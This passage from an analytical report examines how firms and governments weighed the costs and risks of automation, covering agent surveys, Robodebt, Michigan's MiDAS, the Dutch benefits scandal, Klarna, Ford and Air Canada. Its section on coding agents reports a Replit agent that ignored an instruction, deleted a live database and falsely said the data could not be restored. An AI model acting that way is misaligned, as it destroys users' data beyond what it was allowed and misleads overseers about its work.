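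Managers also have personal reasons to be cautious. Rabin and Bazerman recall the old saying that no one was ever fired for buying an IBM computer. An employee who bought a cheaper brand that failed would take the blame, while the money wasted on an IBM would go unnoticed. A buyer of AI agents may likewise pay more for a famous vendor whose agent is no safer. This caution is compatible with the finding that nobody gets credit for preventing problems, because the two concern different failures. A manager has much more to fear from a breakdown that colleagues will notice next week and trace to the purchase than from a lawsuit in five years.

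Rabin and Bazerman observe that sales staff often take too much risk and lawyers too little, so a company can make both mistakes at once. For example, its sales department may deploy a careless agent while its legal department spends months reviewing a harmless one.

Rabin and Bazerman argue mostly from arithmetic and laboratory results, so they don't show how often companies overpay for protection. They also make exceptions for losses that could destroy the company and for risks that strike together, which include some agent risks. A company that runs 20 agents on the same underlying model is closer to making one large bet than 20 small ones. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of such models. The argument for ignoring risk is therefore strongest for small, unrelated errors, such as a wrong refund, and weakest for the rare disasters that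 managers are most likely to overlook.

### Surveys of firms that use agents

Since late 2025, several companies have surveyed the people who buy and run AI agents. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, describes a survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) presents a poll the company commissioned from The Harris Poll. Oriserve's *When 66% of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents Without Human Review* summarizes a June 2026 survey by VB Pulse, the research brand of the technology news site VentureBeat. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* covers a survey by Sinch.

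| Who paid for or ran the survey | What they sell | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workato and Amazon Web Services | Automation software and cloud computing | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | 6% fully trust agents with core processes, and 72% say the benefits of agents outweigh the risks |
| WitnessAI | Security software for AI | 300 senior US executives | 91% are concerned that agents increase financial risk, and 64% say the value outweighs it |
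| VentureBeat | Technology news | 157 people at large organizations | Half have released an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed customers |
| Sinch | Communications software | 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries | 74% have withdrawn a customer-facing agent |

The gap between 6% and 72% may reflect the limits companies place on agents rather than disregard for their own doubts. In that survey, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% confined them to supervised work or processes outside the core of the business. A company that uses an agent only to reset passwords can sensibly distrust it with payroll and still think its benefits outweigh its risks. WitnessAI's 91% is also less dramatic than it sounds, since it includes the 32% who were only "slightly concerned".

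Answers like these can't show whether a company gave risk too little weight. In the worked example, all five firms, including the one that bought the better agent, could say that the benefits of agents outweigh the risks, because each may be comparing its agent with having none. None of the four surveys reports the chance of loss a company assumed, the actual chance, or how much a safer agent would have cost.

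The sponsors' interests add to the problem. Workato sells software that connects and controls agents, and its survey asked companies about their plans to buy such software. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, reported that satisfaction with that infrastructure predicted success better than spending or governance did. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and which answers to publicize. A company that sells safeguards for agents gains most if readers believe that agents are worth having but not yet under control, which is what the surveys by Workato and WitnessAI report.

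Only 46% of the executives WitnessAI surveyed said that their chief financial officer actively models the returns and risks of AI. Another 38% said that finance staff review AI spending but don't separately model the risk. In those companies, the budget includes the price of an agent but not the expected loss. Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's chief executive, says the risk and value of agents "were assumptions, not estimates".

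A company without an estimate can overestimate or underestimate its losses. WitnessAI also asked the executives what share of yearly revenue regulators' penalties could put at risk if an uncontrolled AI system exposed sensitive data, and 60% said 3% or more. The typical incident in Romanosky's data cost 0.4% of revenue. The figures don't conflict, because the executives were imagining a bad case, but those who answered 3% or more were not treating the loss as zero.

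Some of the reported costs are hard to believe. Among companies with AI incidents, 22% put the total for the year at $10 million or more, yet only 9% of respondents said their worst incident cost at least $5 million. So at least one company in ten would have needed three or more incidents, each costing less than $5 million, to reach its total. It's more likely that many respondents were guessing.

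The people who approve agents may also know less about them than the people who run them. WitnessAI found that 68% of top executives, but only 46% of vice presidents, were fully confident that they could see which AI tools and agents had access to company data. Top executives could be misjudging the risk. However, nothing indicates that the two groups worked at the same companies, so the vice presidents may have been describing messier systems.

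### Failures after release and withdrawn agents

The VentureBeat survey comes closest to measuring whether companies can judge an agent before they release it. Half of the companies had released an agent or feature that passed its tests and then failed customers, and one in four had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted the automated tests they relied on.

These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because a company that releases many agents has many chances to release a bad one. If each agent has a 3.4% chance of such a failure, a company that releases 20 has an even chance of at least one. The headline figure of 66% also includes companies that don't yet let agents go live without human review but plan to within a year. Oriserve, which sells voice agents to banks and lenders, emphasizes that larger companies reported more failures than smaller ones, at 54% against 48%. With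 157 respondents, the gap would have to be about 16 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, even if the two groups were the same size.

The Sinch survey is much larger, but its totals are puzzling. In it, 74% of companies reported withdrawing a customer-facing agent, while only 62% reported having agents in production. Either at least 12% tried agents and now run none, or the percentages describe different groups. The most common reason for withdrawal was the exposure of customer data, and customers bear part of that loss. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

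Companies with the most mature controls withdrew agents more often, at 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says these companies notice failures sooner. They may also have more agents to withdraw, since a company that relies heavily on agents has more reason to build controls.

Withdrawing an agent can even be part of a good plan. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the cheaper agent will cause $200,000 a year in small, frequent errors and a 30% chance that it will cause no more than the better one. Buying it for a year would save $120,000 but bring $140,000 in expected errors. A three-month trial would save $30,000 and bring $35,000 in expected errors, for an expected loss of $5,000, but the firm would learn which kind of agent it has. If the agent is good, the firm keeps it and saves another $90,000 over the rest of the year. At a 30% chance, that is worth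 $27,000 on average, so the trial is worthwhile even though 70% of the firms that run one will withdraw the agent.

This reasoning works only for failures that show up quickly. A short trial will almost certainly miss the rare $10 million claim, so withdrawal rates provide a lot of evidence about common errors but almost none about the abstract ones.

Many leaders also hold back before anything has gone wrong. Trout and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum article from January 2026 in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. They also cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, and several co-authors work for other insurers. These companies gain if businesses worry about AI. Still,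 leaders who slow down are giving the risk some weight, as the managers who watched the job-loss video did. The 60% figure doesn't show whether they slowed down by the right amount.

### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Some companies that replaced employees with AI have since hired people again. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing company that earns money when businesses hire. About 29% of the companies had rehired for jobs they had eliminated. Asked what had gone wrong, about 40% of managers said AI couldn't replace employees' knowledge of the company, 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% said they had seen disappointing productivity gains.

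The research firm Gartner found much less rehiring in a survey of 275 customer service leaders, which Gibson (2026) reports in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*. Only 21% had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. In response to a separate question, 7% said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If every department that rehired had cut staff because of AI, a third of the departments that made such cuts had already reversed at least part of them.

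Company personnel records also show a steady rise in the share of former employees returning, according to TechSpot, which mentions data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. These records don't rely on managers' guesses, but they don't show whether AI had anything to do with the workers' departure.

Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, says that companies get into trouble when they cut staff based on what they expect AI to do instead of what it has already done. They misjudge an agent's benefits more than its rare dangers. The resulting slow service and overworked staff hurt the company within months, and managers can see both.

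The 38% who underestimated quality control made a mistake that matters more for the choice between agents. In the worked example, the cheaper agent with human review cost only $20,000 a year less than the better one, so the better agent would have cost less overall if review had gone more than 20% over budget. A company can therefore choose the wrong agent by underestimating an ordinary staffing cost, even if it judges the chance of a disaster correctly.

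## Automated decision failures in government

Public inquiries can show what an organization believed about a risk when it decided to automate, which surveys rarely do, because inquiries can make officials hand over emails and testify under oath. Three governments that replaced human judgment with software or rigid rules have left unusually full records: Australia with its Robodebt scheme, the US state of Michigan with its MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the Netherlands with its childcare benefits. The people these governments wrongly accused could not switch to another provider.

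### Robodebt in Australia

In May 2015 the Australian government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the money was to come from people who had supposedly understated their earnings while on benefits, and the effort to collect it became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, reconstructed its history, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years and expected them to save A$1.1 billion gross, or about A$1,270 per review.

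A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office one total for a longer period. That period was often the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked only part of it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme's software divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who couldn't, or who never replied, received a demand to repay any benefits above what the average income would have allowed.

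Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job and lives on benefits from January to June. Australia's financial year runs from July to June, so the employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Suppose also that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. (The real amounts depended on the type of benefit.)

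| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full benefit |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment the software inferred | None | A$200 |

The 13 fortnights on benefits produce a debt of A$2,600, which a 10% penalty raises to A$2,860, even though the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

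The old system had caught such errors. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay dates. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, the person had often agreed that the result reflected their real income. The Royal Commission found that under Robodebt, people had to disprove the tax office figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

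From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people got in touch after receiving a letter, so the department could expect the software to average the earnings of most of the rest. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

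Warnings began before the scheme. The table draws on a summary of the commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Department of Social Services, which appears in the table, was responsible for benefits law.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In a test, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from debts that staff worked out by hand | Human Services | Kept developing the plan |
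| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Social Services' lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging conflicted with the law | Senior officials in both departments | Human Services took the word "averaging" out of the draft brief |
| February 2015 | The brief still mentioned that the plan needed a change in the law | Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services | Approved further work; in March, Cabinet saw a version that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
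| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services | Did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said the law did not allow it | Social Services | Paid the firm but never had the advice finalized |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, agreed | Human Services, and the minister five weeks later | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

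The best chance to end the scheme early came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, examined it. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion supporting averaging and held back a contradictory one from 2014. When the Ombudsman asked again, officials supplied both and falsely claimed that the opinions differed because the process had changed in between. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

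The losses fell on people with little money. The department took repayments out of current benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after those who had left the system. Some people first learned of a debt from a collector. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

The government stopped basing debts only on averaging five years after the first legal advice. In May 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It settled a class action that November, and in 2022 group members shared about A$112 million in compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of them got less than A$300 and one in four got less than A$50.

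Their lawyers appealed, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on June 23, 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to keep the payments from reducing other benefits. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of the year, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

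The scheme cost the government about A$1.63 billion, nearly as much as the A$1.7 billion it was supposed to save, and refunds had largely wiped out that saving. The total includes the commission's estimate of A$971 million to set up, run and deal with the scheme, which Shorten quotes in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. It also includes A$112 million for the first settlement and A$548.5 million in all for the second, the amount in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The New Daily gives a higher figure, more than A$2.4 billion, probably because it counts the A$1.75 billion of debts that the government wrote off. Those debts and the two settlements add up to A$2.41 billion. Canceling a debt that nobody owed isn't really a cost, so A$1.63 billion is the better measure of what the government lost.

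Individuals have faced few consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, but it was not applying the legal definition of corruption.

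### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old computer system. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists lower operating costs, better customer service and more accurate data among the system's goals. MiDAS checked whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and, in many cases, decided on its own that they had committed fraud and set the penalty. State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the benefits, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties.

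Michigan also averaged earnings. It had people's wages by quarter and spread each quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for one month and been unemployed for the next two seemed to have worked while claiming benefits.

MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings without staff and passed another 22,589 cases to an investigator. The agency later reviewed all of these cases. According to SBAM, an association of small businesses in Michigan, the agency reversed 85% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. If investigators had done as well on the first group, they would have prevented about 16,000 false accusations. This estimate is rough because cases were not assigned to investigators at random.

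Investigators in Michigan still got nearly half of their cases wrong. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Reviewers who rely on the same faulty figures as the software will repeat its mistakes, even if they work carefully.

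The agency should have noticed the problem from its own caseload. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. A federal lawsuit began that month, and in August the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. Two state audits followed in 2016. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, and that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

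People accused of jobless fraud paid before they disputed the accusations. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* cites a statement by Democrats in the state legislature that some families had missed rent and car payments, lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

The automatic decisions lasted 22 months, but the agency did not finish reviewing them until 2017. The refunds came to $20.8 million, or about $470 for each reversed finding. In 2022, nine years after MiDAS went live, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for another $20 million. The total of about $41 million excludes the cost of the reviews and appeals, and it is hard to compare with a promised saving because lower costs were only one of several goals. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit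 addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) shows that the agency was still planning to replace MiDAS.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch politicians wanted less fraud and cheaper administration but, unlike Australia's, did not promise one large savings figure. The tax authority, which paid the childcare benefit, prepared a business case for closer monitoring. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal found that officials had an incentive to recover as much money as possible because they had to prove the new methods worked.

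From 2013 a statistical model gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials investigated the parents with high scores without knowing what had raised them. Being a foreign national raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in this way. Much of the damage, though, came from rules that people applied. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, examined three of them:

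- Under "all or nothing", a parent who made any error had to repay the whole benefit. A parent who received €12,000 and could not document €300 of costs would owe €12,000.
- Under "80/20", the authority acted against a whole group of parents at once, on the assumption that about 80% were guilty.
- Under "malice/gross negligence", parents whom officials put in that category could not repay in installments.

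Under these rules, officials no longer checked whether the penalty fit each family's mistake. The law had no hardship clause, and the inquiry found that for years the courts applied it more harshly than its text required.

Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. Letters to their minister followed over the next year. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one large case and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman published a critical report about several hundred families that August, but the government treated the matter as an isolated case. The "all or nothing" approach to repayment ended only after a ruling by the country's highest administrative court in October 2019.

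By then, parents had lived with the demands for up to six years. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that the authority had labeled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters over the smallest mistakes, and that some lost their jobs, marriages or homes. Other parents had their children taken into care. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) describes one couple who were still fighting to get their children back.

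The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each affected family at least €30,000. For 10,000 families, that would have cost €300 million. The eventual bill has run to several billion euros, partly because the authority had accused far more than 10,000 parents. To pay quickly, the government checked each application only lightly. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed officials and internal documents, reports that at least 20,000 people who were not victims received compensation. At €30,000 each, those payments would total €600 million. If the report is right, the government checked too little twice, harming first the parents and then taxpayers.

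A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice" and warned that the same thing could happen again.

### What the officials knew

None of these failures was rare. An official who had heard that 95% of averaged debts were wrong could not have dismissed the errors as too unlikely to matter, so a tendency to ignore low-probability risks doesn't explain Robodebt. The harm was abstract in other ways, because it took a legal form, happened to strangers and appeared in no budget. The Australian budget counted every expected repayment as a saving and had no entry for repayments that people did not owe.

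Some decision-makers really did not know. Australian ministers who saw only the Cabinet proposal had no reason to suspect that it relied on averaging, because officials who did know kept this from them. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results of the 2015 pilots, but an internal email then recorded that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission thought that either someone had told her the results aloud or staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

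Kunreuther and Pauly's model, in which people skip information that costs more than it is worth, does not fit these officials. Social Services had already paid for the law firm's advice in 2018, and finalizing it would have cost very little. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, the commission concluded that the chief lawyer at Human Services had not recommended independent advice in a similar episode a year earlier because she knew that senior managers did not want to hear it. The officials behaved like the students who chose not to click a button that would have shown them what a stranger would receive.

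Officials misjudged how much the scheme would save. The plan assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined files would yield large debts. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies for each of those years, and the commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The online system also failed so often that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. The department had counted on software that did not yet work, much like the companies Gartner describes that cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Better information about the benefits could have stopped the scheme even if nobody had cared about the harm.

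Officials also knew that the losses would fall on others, which explains the delay better than it explains the original decision. When the tribunal canceled a debt, Human Services corrected only that debt and carried on. If two out of every 100 people with a false debt appeal, and each appeal costs the department A$1,000, a false debt costs it A$20 on average. The false debt in the worked example brings in A$2,860 from anyone who pays it. In the verification model, A$20 is a very low price per uncaught failure. Australia was not judgment-proof, since it could easily have paid for all the harm, but for years it did not have to.

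That changed in 2019, when two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, which the Royal Commission saw as an attempt to end the case without a ruling. In the second case, the court declared that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government offered refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that it was bound to lose part of the class action. Officials learned little new about the error rate between 2014 and 2020, but the amount the government stood to pay rose enormously. Information probably played some part too, because the Solicitor-General's opinion carried more authority than the earlier ones.

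The Dutch record contains the clearest evidence that officials saw a risk and accepted it. The "80/20" approach meant pursuing parents who had done nothing wrong, and its name included their estimated share. The inquiry listed "fear of the financial and legal consequences" among the reasons for the long delay in helping them. Dutch officials had a better excuse than Australian ones, however, because judges had upheld the "all or nothing" policy for years, and someone who relied on those rulings could honestly believe it was lawful, if cruel.

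Michigan's motives are less clear. The agency ended the automatic decisions before any court had ordered it to pay damages, which suggests it learned from its mistakes. But it left most of the old findings in place. In December 2016, after a partial review had shown that 93% of the findings it covered were wrong, a member of Congress was still calling for a review of the rest (Michigan Public, 2016). The audits document MiDAS's errors but not what its managers expected in 2013.

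The least likely explanation for Robodebt is that it was a sound trade of quality for cost. Officials knew before the launch that the method was usually wrong and probably unlawful, and the scheme ended up costing about as much as it was supposed to save. The same objection doesn't apply to automation in general. Michigan upheld about 30% of its fraud findings, and some Dutch parents had cheated, so both governments had a real problem to solve. They could have kept the software to pick out suspicious cases and paid staff to check them, as Australia did before 2015.

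### Learning from failures alone

These three cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automated decisions fail or which warnings matter. Suppose that 100 public bodies automate a decision, that five of the systems fail, and that lawyers had objected to all five. If lawyers also objected to 45 of the systems that worked, then a system with a legal objection has a 10% chance of failing, compared with 5% overall, and the objection is useful evidence. If they objected to all 95 that worked, the objection is not evidence of failure. Someone who studies only the five failures can't tell which of these is true.

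Error rates based on appeals can be too high because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. In Michigan, judges rejected 92% of the fraud findings that people appealed, but the agency's full review reversed 70%. Even the 70% figure is the error rate for fraud accusations only, not for all the decisions that MiDAS made.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, of which about 10,000 became exhibits, but an official in 2015 saw the important emails mixed in with all the others. This excuses someone who overlooked a warning much better than it excuses officials who read one and then deleted the word "averaging".

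Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has had better results with a statistical model that it has used since 2016 to score reports of child neglect and abuse. Employees see the score and decide whether to investigate. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University found in a 2019 evaluation that the tool modestly improved the identification of children who needed help. In 2022, researchers led by Hao-Fei Cheng found that the model alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated, and that employees' decisions cut the gap to nine points. The comparison with Robodebt is loose, because choosing whom to investigate is a different task from demanding money. But Allegheny County kept the human check that Australia removed, and its employees corrected some of the model's errors.

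None of these systems was an AI agent. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules, which are easy to test because they make the same mistake every time. If 95% of averaged debts are wrong, someone who recalculates five by hand has about one chance in three million of finding no error. Australian officials therefore had much better evidence than most deployers of agents will ever have about rare failures, but they still went ahead.

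## Automation failures in companies

Some companies that automated badly changed course within weeks, whereas Australia kept Robodebt running for more than four years. One possible reason is that the companies were losing their own money. In four of the cases in this section, the loss fell mainly on the company, and in two it fell, or allegedly fell, on customers. Only some of the systems were AI agents, but every company had to weigh a visible saving against errors it might not notice for some time.

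### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. On August 21 the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and let the workers stay, move to another job at the bank or leave.

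Calls had in fact risen. According to the Augusta-Margaret River Times, managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The bank told reporters that it should have been more thorough and, according to the Cootamundra Herald, apologized to the workers.

The bank may have been right about how many calls the bot handled but wrong about how many staff it still needed. If demand had grown by 3,000 calls a week and the bot had handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. Even without that growth, 2,000 calls a week shared among 45 people is about 44 each, or nine a day. Forty-five jobs was too many to cut unless each call took most of an hour or the bot saved time in other ways.

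The correction took about four weeks, including a three-week review reported in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank was under pressure from long phone queues and from its workers, who had campaigned for weeks, the union told Information Age. The people who stood to lose their jobs therefore had an organization to argue for them.

### Coding agents that deleted data

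A firm bears most of the loss when an agent destroys the firm's records. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted live databases and wiped users' home directories with single commands, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses, which leaves the user to pay.

In the best-known case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing whether he could build a commercial application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored it himself. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized on X and said the company was starting to separate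 test databases from live ones automatically.

Nobody claimed a particular saving in this case, and the quality measure was whether the application worked. Lemkin's safeguard was an instruction, which an agent can fail to follow. A separate test database would have cost little and made the mistake harmless. Since the loss would be his own, going without one suggests that Lemkin misjudged the risk, but he may have assumed that Replit already kept test and live data separate.

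Replit corrected its product quickly even though the lost data belonged to a customer. Lemkin was describing the failure to a large audience of potential customers, so Replit could lose a lot of future business, as in the model where buyers leave after a bad answer. A company that loses data in private may get a slower response from its vendor.

Checking a small number of dangerous actions may prevent most of the damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* scores each step an agent takes by how much harm it could do, and the most important factor was whether the step could be undone. In a simulation based on 1,000 recorded coding sessions, intervening only when it would avoid more loss than it cost reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

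### Klarna's AI assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI customer service assistant worldwide in early 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. Because the figure compares only spending on suppliers, it does not include the cost of worse answers.

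Klarna did measure its AI assistant's quality, reporting that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the key measure was whether the AI made fewer mistakes than people on average.

Average satisfaction can hide poor service for the customers who most need help. Suppose 90% of requests are simple. On those, 92% of customers are satisfied with the AI and 90% with a person. On the difficult ones, 60% are satisfied with the AI and 80% with a person. Overall satisfaction is then 88.8% with the AI and 89% with a person, so the two seem equal, although customers with difficult problems are much worse off with the AI. Siemiatkowski later described a similar split, saying that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while satisfaction with complex ones tends to be higher with a skilled person (March,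 2025, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*).

About 15 months after the launch, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight, which had lowered quality. In the interview, published in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he also said customers should always be able to reach a person. He didn't say what had alerted him to the lower quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions.

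Klarna's return to hiring people was much smaller than many headlines implied. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new program began with two human agents and that a spokesperson told Fortune Klarna was still "very much" putting AI first. By November 2025, the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million.

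Klarna's costs suggest that the automation saved money. CX Dive reports that the cost of customer service fell from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 two years later, although the first figure dates from a year before the assistant launched, so other changes probably contributed. In the third quarter of 2025, Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations, 19% more than a year earlier, but it had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. These figures do not show how many customers left because of poor service.

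### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives explained how the carmaker had improved its quality. Charles Poon, who leads vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had mistakenly expected that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees. They lead meetings to find problems early, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools.

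Ford began bringing back experienced people around 2023. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) puts the cost of defects that year at $1 billion, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Ford has not published how much it expected its AI tools to save.

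AI was only part of the reason Ford lost experienced engineers. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs, which Ford presented as a way to become more agile. Ford (2026) lists the veteran engineers among many changes. The company also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, put those departments under one executive and tested its software much more heavily. Its announcement does not mention AI replacing engineers. Ford still uses AI for inspection, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants.

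Ford measures its recovery partly with a survey by the research firm J.D. Power of the problems owners report in the first 90 days. Ford rose from 15th among mainstream brands in 2023 to first in 2026. It was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States, because a recall can come years after a car leaves the factory. A manager who cut engineers in 2019 could have looked successful for several years. Liz Door, Ford's supply chain chief, said that it is easy to celebrate heroes who fix problems and that the company now wants to celebrate zero defects.

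### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada rejected Moffatt's application because its policy did not allow refunds after travel.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Ivanova puts the refund at $880, which appears to be the amount Moffatt asked for.

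The decision does not include how much the chatbot saved or how accurate it was. If each chat cost C$5 less than a phone call, 163 chats would have covered the award, although legal fees and bad publicity cost the airline more. The number of other customers who received wrong answers matters more, since few people would spend over a year pursuing C$650.

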